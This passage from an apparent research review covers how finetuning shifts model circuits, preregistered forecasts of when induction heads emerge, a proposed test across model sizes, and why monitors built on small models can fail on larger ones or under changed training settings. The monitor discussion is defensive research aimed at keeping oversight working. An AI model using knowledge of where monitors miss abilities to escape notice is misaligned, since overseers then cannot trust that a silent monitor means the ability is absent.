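A circuit found today may also be a poor guide to what a model will use after more training. Some developers try to limit side effects by locating the circuit for a task, freezing all other components and training only that circuit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption behind this practice on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using 15 datasets. While they finetuned all of a model's parameters, they repeatedly searched for the circuit and calculated its distance from the original:

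distance = Σ |I(before) − I(after)|

where I is the effect on the output of intervening on one connection, and the sum covers all connections.

Finetuning changed the models' circuits substantially, even for tasks the models already did well on. On a test of grammatical gender that one model already got more than 85 per cent right, many of the important components changed. Attention components changed much more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues conclude that finetuning only the original circuit can freeze components that the model would otherwise have come to use. They attribute the apparent success of earlier methods to tasks that depend mainly on facts stored in MLP layers.

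Some of the measured change in the circuits may come from the circuit search. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found on different samples of the same task, and these agreed less well for attention components than for MLP components, so part of the larger distance for attention could be noise. Their experiments show why researchers should locate a circuit again after further training, but since they concern finetuning, they do not show how circuits differ between model sizes.

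### Forecasts fixed in advance

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that a measure of an image model's representations departed from its normal course about eight epochs before accuracy did. This is weak evidence that the measure gives early warning, because the researchers chose the threshold for counting a departure after seeing the results, and each condition had only one seed. In one case, the early departure came before an improvement, so the signal did not show whether the coming change was good or bad.

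*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closest to a fair test. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different seeds on an artificial language with repeated sequences, and tried to predict when each model would learn to copy repeated tokens. The warning sign was a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, which is the first part of the induction circuit.

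The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order of the warnings almost exactly matched the order in which the models learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold in the training loss ranked the models equally well but was crossed only 50 steps before they learned to copy, so it was closer to detecting the change than predicting it.

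Howe then fixed a rule: once the head's score reached 0.10, the ability should follow 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe recorded this rule publicly before training new models, and did the same for a revised rule later:

| Rule | New condition | Forecasts correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
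| 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning | Different learning rate | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe counted false alarms in models that could not learn induction, for example because their training data contained no repetition.

The rule had to be revised because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between warning and ability. After a warning at step 5,000, the revised rule predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800, so the latest predicted step is 1.23 times the earliest. This range is only slightly narrower than the spread among the first 30 models, where the latest step was 1.31 times the earliest. The rule is therefore most useful when changed training settings make the usual timing unknown.

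Howe also tried to make the warning fail by using a new language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason unrelated to copying. The ten models that could not learn induction still formed the warning head and used it for this other purpose, so the rule gave a false alarm for all of them. When Howe also required early signs of copying at the same checkpoint, there were no false alarms, and the median warning came 1,900 steps in advance.

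Published checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events. In OLMo-2, the warning head was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. But the next checkpoint Howe reports is at 21 billion tokens, and public models usually have only one training run each, so these data cannot test forecasts for single runs.

Training data may predict whether a circuit will form as well as when. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text in which they controlled how often a token recurred (A) and how often the same token followed it again (B). The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that did not was approximately

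B = 0.156 × A^(−0.378)

The same token has to follow about 89 per cent of the time if recurrences make up 1 per cent of tokens, but only about 37 per cent of the time if they make up 10 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues fitted this boundary to the same 60 models, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

### A test across model sizes

Howe predicted changes over training time. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test for a change of pathway between model sizes. Snell and colleagues forecast the loss at which larger models would start to beat chance, but made no prediction about circuits. A fair test would have to specify the following before anyone trains the larger models, here with invented predictions for the rhyming task:

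| What to fix in advance | Example | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Heads near the middle layer will copy the rhyme to the line break | Treating any internal difference as a success |
| Size | The route will appear between 17 and 21 billion parameters | Choosing the threshold afterwards |
| Causal effect | Replacing the line break's vector will change at least half of the rhymes, up from under 10 per cent | Mistaking unused information for a route |
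| Seeds | This will hold in at least 8 of 10 runs at each larger size | Mistaking luck for an effect of size |
| Controls | A second family, with different training data, will not form the route | Ignoring false alarms |

The prediction should describe the components by function and relative depth, and the model sizes should be close together. Steps of about 20 per cent between 12 and 27 billion parameters add four intermediate sizes, making six in total. With ten seeds each, that requires 60 training runs. The route could appear in any of the five gaps between sizes. A random guess would be right one time in five, so researchers would need correct predictions on several tasks.

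Few organisations could afford this with models as large as Gemma 3. Researchers could start more cheaply with the abstract pattern task on which transformers with 0.5 million and 86 million parameters first learned different mechanisms. They could train models of sizes in between, predict where the mechanism changes, and vary depth and width separately.

### Monitors designed on small models

Until such tests exist, a monitor that works on small models needs to be rechecked on each larger one. Howe's experiments on grokking show that a monitor can fail even when the model's size stays the same. In ordinary runs, the overall size of the weights gave early warning that a network would generalise. When Howe changed the training method so that the weights no longer followed their usual course, the median warning time fell to zero. A probe for the content the network was learning still gave thousands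 of steps' notice, but was more prone to false alarms. Another probe seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but a test fixed in advance showed that it mostly detected the change in training method.

Developers should recalibrate a monitor whenever they change the learning rate, batch size or training data, and find the monitored circuit again after further training. They also need closely spaced checkpoints, because a warning comes too late if the ability appears before the next measurement. They should raise an alarm only when an intervention or early signs of the behaviour provide evidence that the model uses the component for the task.

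The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a larger model may gain the same ability through a route that the monitor does not track. Howe also notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models usually train each one only once, without comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, so they cannot measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm at that scale. Howe suggests building a library of such runs by removing the training data that an ability needs.
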